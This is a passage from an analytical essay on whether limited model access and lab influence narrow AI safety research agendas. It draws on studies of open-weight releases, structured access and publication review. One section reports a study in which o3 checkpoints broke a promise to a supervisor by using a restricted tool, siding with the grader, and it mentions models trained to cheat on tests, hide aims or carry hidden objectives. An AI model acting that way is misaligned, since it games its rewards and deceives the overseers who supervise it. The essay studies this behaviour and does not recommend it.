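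Neither Drexler nor Filan blames restricted access or accuses the labs of steering others towards current models. Dan Hendrycks's complaint about mechanistic interpretability comes closer, but it is about who promoted the method, and outsiders could work on it with open models.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that too much of the effort goes into the models themselves. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one. They call societal resilience "the most neglected component today".

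They criticise the belief that superintelligence will transform society by itself, whatever laws, professions and organisations stand in its way. They write that many AI chief executives hold this view, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. They argue that both groups can pay too little attention to how institutions could adapt.

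Kapoor and colleagues present the neglect of resilience as one of their founding beliefs, not as a measured finding. They also have an interest in the claim, since the post launches their own research organisation, STABL, which will work on resilience. The existing counts can't confirm or refute the claim. Arb Research leaves out policy and misuse, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and social factors, so both would miss most resilience research even if there were a lot of it. Much of that research wouldn't require a model's weights, so closed weights are an unlikely reason for any neglect.

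### Researchers who dispute the charge

Some safety researchers point to their own careers as evidence of variety. The researcher who denied that the field was a monoculture in the days of Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had started work on safety before reading *Superintelligence*. This researcher knew of the institute but disliked its approach, and described bringing different tools and intuitions, including a better sense of numerical algorithms. Another participant in the discussion suspected that such people were rare, and worried that researchers with the same intellectual background would make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes of this kind are the obstacle that made variety less useful in the earlier version of Kitcher's model.

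Other researchers accept that the field is close-knit and defend this as efficient. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for Dovetail, a small research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. His team works on agent foundations, so the preference for familiar people extends beyond the labs and the research agendas they favor. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that waiting three months for a conference to publish a paper is like waiting three years in other fields.

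The 17 interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* can be used to argue either that AI safety research is narrowing or that it isn't. Interviewees disagreed about a lot, but "being too insular" and "not enough independent thought" were among the mistakes they mentioned most often. They were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations and governance, and frontier labs were already investing in the first two.

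The choice of interviewees affects both findings. The interviewer looked for people with a range of opinions, which may have made the field seem more divided than it is. But all of them took the risk of an existential catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. Several criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but nobody from the institute took part. The sample therefore lacked some of the people most likely to disagree with the rest.

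Academics have also described demand from students and funders as a reason for convergence. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on interpretability, wrote in 2024 that students need advisers and funders need people to give grants to. According to Transformer, this demand pushed some university researchers in language processing to embrace mechanistic interpretability. It could have done so even if every model had been open.

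### Publication review inside OpenAI

A former OpenAI employee, who asked to remain anonymous for fear of professional retaliation, told Transformer about pressure on what the company's researchers publish. The employee described its review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than the quality of the work.

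The employee said the review also affected which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on something that may never be cleared. If that is right, the review stops some research before there is a draft to suppress. Publication counts would show fewer papers on the subject, but not why.

Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, gave Transformer a milder account under his own name. He felt "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side of the company, and said there was still room for research without a commercial use. He thought it was probably harder to stay insulated now. The two accounts may describe different years or teams. OpenAI's reviewers have also approved some unwelcome findings for publication, such as its 2025 paper on models that misbehave in many areas after training on bad advice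 in a narrow one.

Safety staff can also influence a company. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits them with winning a significant share of computing power for alignment research, and says researchers are quick to criticise labs whose safeguards they consider too weak. It also reports the fear that companies use this work to look responsible while continuing to build more powerful models.

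Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but they may have left because they were unhappy. Current staff risk their jobs if they complain, so their silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Critics outside the labs often have an alternative to promote, as Kapoor and colleagues do. Anyone who avoided AI safety because it seemed closed to their ideas is unlikely to appear in a survey of people who have published in it.

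### A code for safety claims

Navaie, of Lancaster University, proposes a code of conduct for safety research. It would leave researchers free to choose their topics but require more evidence for what they claim. They would have eight duties:

- Publish research plans in advance, and release code, data and models.
- Report failures, funding and conflicts of interest.
- Make claims no stronger than the evidence.
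- Have an independent team try to break any major result.
- Keep datasets and models available and documented.
- Publish critical reviews alongside the work.
- Keep an up-to-date list of what remains uncertain.
- Separate speculation from fact.

The requirements increase with the stakes. Someone exploring an early idea would only have to label conjectures, list uncertainties and declare conflicts of interest. A company that used a finding to justify releasing a model would normally have to meet all eight.

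The code would require researchers to disclose any access to models, computing power or tests that an outsider couldn't get. It would also let a lab keep sensitive material from the public if the lab shared it with vetted outsiders who wanted to repeat the work. Such an arrangement could have given Kantamneni and colleagues Anthropic's dataset, which they didn't have when they wanted to check the company's favourable result for sparse autoencoders.

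Navaie's evidence that such checks are missing is still limited. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, he found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%. The measure also misses any check done after publication, as the tests of sparse autoencoders were.

In a second exercise, Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each duty. The results are less bleak than his summary of them. He describes independent verification as near zero in every group of papers, but in his table it scores 1, meaning partly met, for both the interpretability paper and the robustness paper, and averages 0.75 for the four papers on learning from human preferences.

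If only one lab adopted the code, it would take on burdens that its competitors avoided. Navaie therefore wants conferences, funders and regulators to require the code, and suggests that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent results. Those grants would pay for replication that the race to be first discourages. They could also give outsiders a reason to test the labs' favourite methods earlier, if the labs give them access to the models.

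## Whether agendas follow evidence or access

Researchers' own accounts can't settle whether limited access to models changes what they study, because few people know what they would have studied with better access. Checking whether research topics changed when access changed is more informative.

### What each explanation predicts

If evidence is leading researchers to converge on the same topics, they should change topics after important results, and those inside and outside the labs should shift together. If access is the cause, they should change topics when a model or feature appears or disappears, and their work should concentrate on questions that the available models allow them to study.

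| Explanation | When topics should shift | Who should shift most |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | After strong results for or against a method | People with and without privileged access alike |
| Access | After a model or feature becomes available or disappears | Those who gained or lost access |
| Funding | After a grantmaker opens or closes a programme | Applicants and grant holders |
| Jobs | After employers change whom they hire | Newcomers and people looking for work |
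| Computing cost | After hardware or free tools make a method cheaper | Groups with small budgets |
| Fashion | After prominent people take up a topic, even without new results | Those who work near them or follow them |

Several of these causes often act at once. When a company releases a strong open-weight model, outsiders gain white-box access, avoid the cost of training a model themselves, and hear a lot about the release. Access also affects the evidence itself: the critical tests of sparse autoencoders in early 2025 all used open models, and if the weights had been closed, the field would probably have learned of the problems later.

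After those tests, Google DeepMind turned away from the method, while Anthropic and many outsiders continued with it. Neither main explanation fits this neatly. Anthropic has full access to its own models and the outsiders don't, so access doesn't explain who continued.

### When outsiders gain access

Meta released its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and made the weights available to researchers under a non-commercial licence. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) treats the release as a natural experiment. It compares about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models with about 4,800 contributors to popular software unrelated to AI. It excludes Meta staff. The outcome is each person's weekly activity on the code-sharing site GitHub relative to their average before the release, so someone who went from 10 to 15 contributions a week counts as up 50%.

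Activity among the language-model researchers dropped in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out the new model, and then climbed for several weeks. Estimates of the increase range from 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the period. OpenAI's closed GPT-4 came out 18 days after LLaMA and produced no visible jump of its own. This fits the access explanation, but activity was already rising when GPT-4 arrived. Habibi warns against strong causal claims, since language-model research was busy at the time and there was no direct data on who used LLaMA.

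Habibi reports that public contributions rose mainly among academics, as one would expect if open weights help people outside companies most. But the evidence for a difference is weak, because the estimate for industry researchers was also positive, at about two thirds of the academic one, and too imprecise to rule out an equal rise.

The study measures how much work people did, not which topics they worked on. If LLaMA attracted people who would otherwise have worked on something other than language models, it made the field both more active and more uniform. *Position* (2025), which argues that labs should have to release small open versions of their models, counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used LLaMA derivatives for red-teaming, jailbreak defence or interpretability. Some of those researchers would have done similar work on GPT-2 or Pythia, so the count needs a baseline.

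Better causal evidence comes from other sciences. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, studied access to images from Landsat, a NASA satellite programme. Between 1985 and 1995 a private operator charged $4,400 per image and prohibited sharing. The US government then took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A study that needed six images, covering three places at two dates, would have cost $26,400 under the old rules and at most $15,000 under the new ones.

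Clouds and technical faults had left some parts of the Earth with many more usable images than others. Nagaraj and colleagues used this accident to compare well-covered areas with poorly covered ones before and after 1995. The chance that a well-covered area featured in at least one paper in a given year rose by about 50% relative to poorly covered areas. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions benefited disproportionately. Newcomers introduced new topics and tended to study neglected regions near home.

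*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) found something similar after agreements in the late 1990s made certain genetically engineered mice cheaper for academics to use. New researchers entered the field and explored more varied directions, and scientists did not create fewer new mice as a result.

Cheaper access can clearly widen a field, but whether it does so in AI safety probably depends on what the labs release. A satellite image is useful to geologists, foresters and epidemiologists, and a model's weights are similarly useful for many kinds of research. Google DeepMind's free sparse-autoencoder dictionaries also improve access, but they serve a single method, so releases like them could easily make research less varied.

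### Which models researchers choose

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles from all sciences and found 157,446 that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Among papers that used only one family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026, while the share using open-weight families reached 44.0%. Researchers therefore switch models quickly when good alternatives appear.

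Availability alone doesn't determine which models researchers use. Meta's Llama models fell from 12.0% of single-family papers in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026, although anyone could still download them. After adjustment, 37.1% of the 2026 papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China, even though both groups can download the same weights. Price, language coverage, familiarity and the difficulty of using American services in China could all contribute.

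Dunivin counted models rather than topics, and safety papers are a tiny part of that count. A similar count of topics in safety research would be a fairly direct test of whether access shapes agendas, but nobody seems to have published one. If access matters, topics that require weights should have grown faster after each strong open release than topics that require only prompts.

### When access is limited or withdrawn

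The most direct testimony about access comes from Bucknall and Trager (2023), who reviewed published work and interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They concluded that access considerably influences which agendas researchers choose. Researchers had dropped some projects, including attempts to understand behaviours that only the most capable models show. Others could run their experiments but not explain the results, because they knew too little about how the developer had trained the model. Limited access affected evaluations least, since most required only prompting the model and reading its answers, preferably after some fine-tuning.

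These interviews date from 2023, and open-weight models have become much stronger since. Researchers facing the same choice today might keep some of those projects. The interviews are still good evidence that access has affected agendas, though not of how large the effect is now.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, set out which conclusions a closed model can support. It is enough for an existence proof, such as showing that a model can deceive a user. Comparing models, or explaining why one behaves as it does, is much harder for three reasons:

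- The developer may change or withdraw the model. On a test of recognising prime numbers, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% in the three months to June 2023, and neither of the GPT-3.5 versions tested is still available.
- The language model is only one part of the product. Outsiders can't tell its behaviour apart from the effects of hidden instructions, filters, search tools or reasoning they don't see.
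- The interface may withhold information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible answer, which researchers need for most methods of estimating its confidence.

If access shaped agendas, outsiders would mostly publish demonstrations on closed models and explanatory work on open ones. The big topics at conferences roughly fit this pattern, since red-teaming often needs only a prompt and interpretability can use open weights. The small topics don't fit, because few people work on multi-agent experiments or agent foundations even though neither needs special access. Few conference papers involve training an open model to misbehave, although anyone can do it.

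Outsiders who see only a model's final answer can't study whether its written reasoning reveals a harmful plan. But Charnock and colleagues note that some outside evaluators have recently received these reasoning traces. Research on chain-of-thought monitoring could therefore split rather than shrink, with chosen partners studying frontier models and everyone else limited to open ones.

OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning is an unusually good test of whether agendas follow access because it is happening in stages. New organisations and inactive customers have already lost the service, while active customers keep it until January 2027. Suppose the number of fine-tuning projects falls from 50 to 30 (40%) among groups cut off early, and from 50 to 45 (10%) among groups that still have access. The 30-percentage-point difference would be an estimate of the effect of losing access, provided both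 sets of groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

That condition is doubtful, since active customers were presumably more interested in fine-tuning already. Researchers might also continue the same project on an open-weight model, so the closure would change the model they use but not their topic. Papers take months to appear, so nobody could run this comparison properly before 2027.

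### A question that needed a partnership

Outsiders cannot study some questions, however good open-weight models become. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026) examined whether reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. This training makes higher-scoring answers more likely.

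A model that follows its developer's intentions behaves exactly like one that follows the grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended. To separate the two, the researchers wrote fictional articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They then measured:

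grader gap = rate of the behaviour in the copy taught that the grader rewards it − rate in the copy taught that the grader rewards the opposite

A large positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The researchers could have stated the preferences in a prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve such odd claims or recognise the test.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs for its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version had rates of 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

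The gap also tended to grow over the run in 14 coding tests, by varying amounts. It changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. In the promise test, both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before the extra training, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The comparison between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

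*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* required several unreleased versions of a frontier model and permission to train them further. Neither an ordinary interface to o3 nor the weights of the finished model would have been enough. According to the OpenAI blog post on the study, six of the eight authors work at Apollo Research.

Outsiders can still use the method. The researchers checked it on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and found that the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Outsiders could look for the same trend in any open model whose developer publishes versions from throughout training, but they could not learn from this whether it occurs in the labs' largest training runs.

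OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an earlier project with Apollo on models that hide their aims. Access determined who could do this research, but it probably didn't draw Apollo to the subject, because Apollo already shared OpenAI's interest in it when the lab gave it deep access. The findings were unflattering to OpenAI, yet the lab published them on its own blog and says the collaboration will continue. A partner chosen by a lab can therefore still report bad news about the lab's models.

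### A popular topic that needs no permission

Mechanistic interpretability is the opposite case, because anyone with an open-weight model has the white-box access it requires. Delaney and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the subject might suit universities particularly well, because researchers can improve the techniques without the largest models and the work lends itself to papers.

Closed weights alone therefore can't explain why interpretability is so popular. If anything, they should have discouraged interpretability research, since outsiders can't check their explanations on the models that matter most. A weaker access explanation, that researchers do interpretability because open weights allow it, is more plausible.

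But open weights allow much besides interpretability. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) lists the methods that each level of access makes possible. White-box access permits interpretability, fine-tuning to uncover dormant abilities, and several kinds of attack that use a model's gradients or internal activations. Access therefore explains why outsiders can do interpretability but doesn't explain why so many prefer it to the alternatives. To account for that preference, we need some of the rival explanations, such as free tools, well-known mentors and the ease of getting a paper out of a small model.

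Of the other possible influences on research agendas, computing cost is the hardest to separate from access. A university that can download a huge model but can't afford to run it has access it can't use. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that academics can have the expertise and independence to scrutinise expensive models, and suggests access to industry's models as one way around the cost. If such a scheme included free computing time, a later change in research topics could be due to either the access or the computing time.

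### Who holds the usage data

Research on AI systems in actual use is scarce in both companies and universities, but probably for different reasons. Companies hold the records of conversations and incidents, so lack of access can't explain why they publish so little. Strauss and colleagues blame incentives, because unwelcome findings could put off customers or lead to stricter regulation. Privacy and contracts with business customers may also limit what companies publish.

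Companies do publish some of this work. Anthropic's Clio tool analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy. However, Strauss and colleagues point out that it covers only people who use Anthropic's own app, not the businesses that build products on its models.

Universities have less to lose from an embarrassing result, but they lack the data and have to rely on incident databases, public tests, and collections of conversations that are old or heavily aggregated. This is a convincing explanation for why some studies are missing, such as estimates of how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in ordinary use. It is less convincing for studies that don't need a company's records. A university could recruit volunteers and observe how using a chatbot for a month affects them, yet very few safety papers study people at all.

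Opening the records would remove an obstacle for universities but would not change the companies' incentives. Strauss and colleagues say that standard monitoring software makes access to the records increasingly feasible. They also note that disclosure might expose companies to legal claims, and think companies will probably need some protection from liability.

### Proposals for wider access

Most proposals are meant to give outsiders what they need without letting them copy the model, an approach known as structured access. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" for trusted researchers. It would provide clearer information about the model, show the probabilities behind its outputs, and allow fine-tuning. It would also include families of related models and stable versions that stay available after newer ones come out.

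Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more access than this. Under what they call "de facto white-box" access, an auditor could run any analysis on a model through an interface that prevents copying of the weights. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the company's own test results.

Some auditors disagree. A practitioner whose company audits algorithms from the outside complains in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) that academics were describing work that mostly happens elsewhere. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and says AI is well suited to it, because auditors can easily repeat their queries and see how the system would behave in practice. The disagreement arises partly because auditors and safety researchers do different jobs. An auditor can find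 out whether a hiring tool favours men by looking at its outputs, but a researcher who suspects that safety training has only hidden a dangerous skill needs to fine-tune the model.

Researchers who have access to a model can also avoid a subject because they fear being sued or losing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, and that some researchers had lost their accounts without warning. The paper asked companies to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. Companies could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

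They also describe how uncertainty can distort the choice of topic. A researcher may study a mild attack instead of a dangerous one, or text instead of more shocking images. Many wait to see what others get away with and then imitate them. Company rules could plausibly narrow research in this way among people who all have the same interface. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

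### What companies and regulators have adopted

By late 2026, outside evaluators had gained more from these proposals than other researchers. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues match these to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, which give evaluators increasing amounts of information about the model. On their reading, prompts and outputs might be enough to evaluate a minor update. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access", which is just as open to interpretation.

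Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that evaluators' access was still inconsistent and often black-box. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published that year by the British defence think tank RUSI, urges companies not to let security concerns obstruct important evaluations. It also recommends a shared vocabulary for levels of access, so the basic terms were not yet settled.

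The idea of a research interface has had less success. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) judged the interfaces of the time too limited for much outside research. OpenAI is now removing fine-tuning and retiring models, the opposite of what Bucknall and Trager recommended. Apollo received deeper access through a partnership, but other researchers can't simply apply for the same access.

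Giving evaluators better access can help them measure the dangers on a company's or regulator's list more accurately. It doesn't help researchers whose questions aren't on the list, so on its own it may strengthen the agendas that labs already favour.

### When companies choose the researchers

Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. Applicants without connections might hear nothing, partly because companies had too few staff to handle the backlog. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that a developer who chooses people by priority area may miss contributions that nobody foresaw, a problem that would remain even if selection were fair and efficient.

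A selective programme can support more unusual projects and still make research less varied. Suppose 100 researchers apply for 20 places, and 30 of them work on subjects the lab doesn't favour. A lottery would give those 30 about six places. If the lab is three times as likely to accept someone from a favoured subject, those 30 would get only two or three. Their projects might have been impossible without the programme, but it helps the favoured subjects much more, with 17 or 18 places.

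Labs can avoid favouritism by releasing something to everyone, but they still choose what to release. On Anthropic's alignment blog, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) published a replica of the company's model with a hidden objective, so that anyone could test auditing methods on it. Outsiders can use it to challenge the lab's methods. The release also makes Anthropic's style of auditing easier to adopt, but it doesn't help researchers who want to study other questions, such as how chatbots affect teenagers.

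Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers. This would reduce the company's influence, although those bodies also favour some subjects over others. A company could also reserve some places for topics outside its own programme. For the remaining places, it could check applicants for competence and security and then draw lots.

A lottery would also provide the evidence this debate lacks. Winners and losers would, on average, have similar interests, funding and job prospects, and would differ only in access. If the winners were working on noticeably different topics from the losers two years later, access would be the reason. If both groups had moved towards the same few agendas, wider access to models would probably do little to diversify the field.
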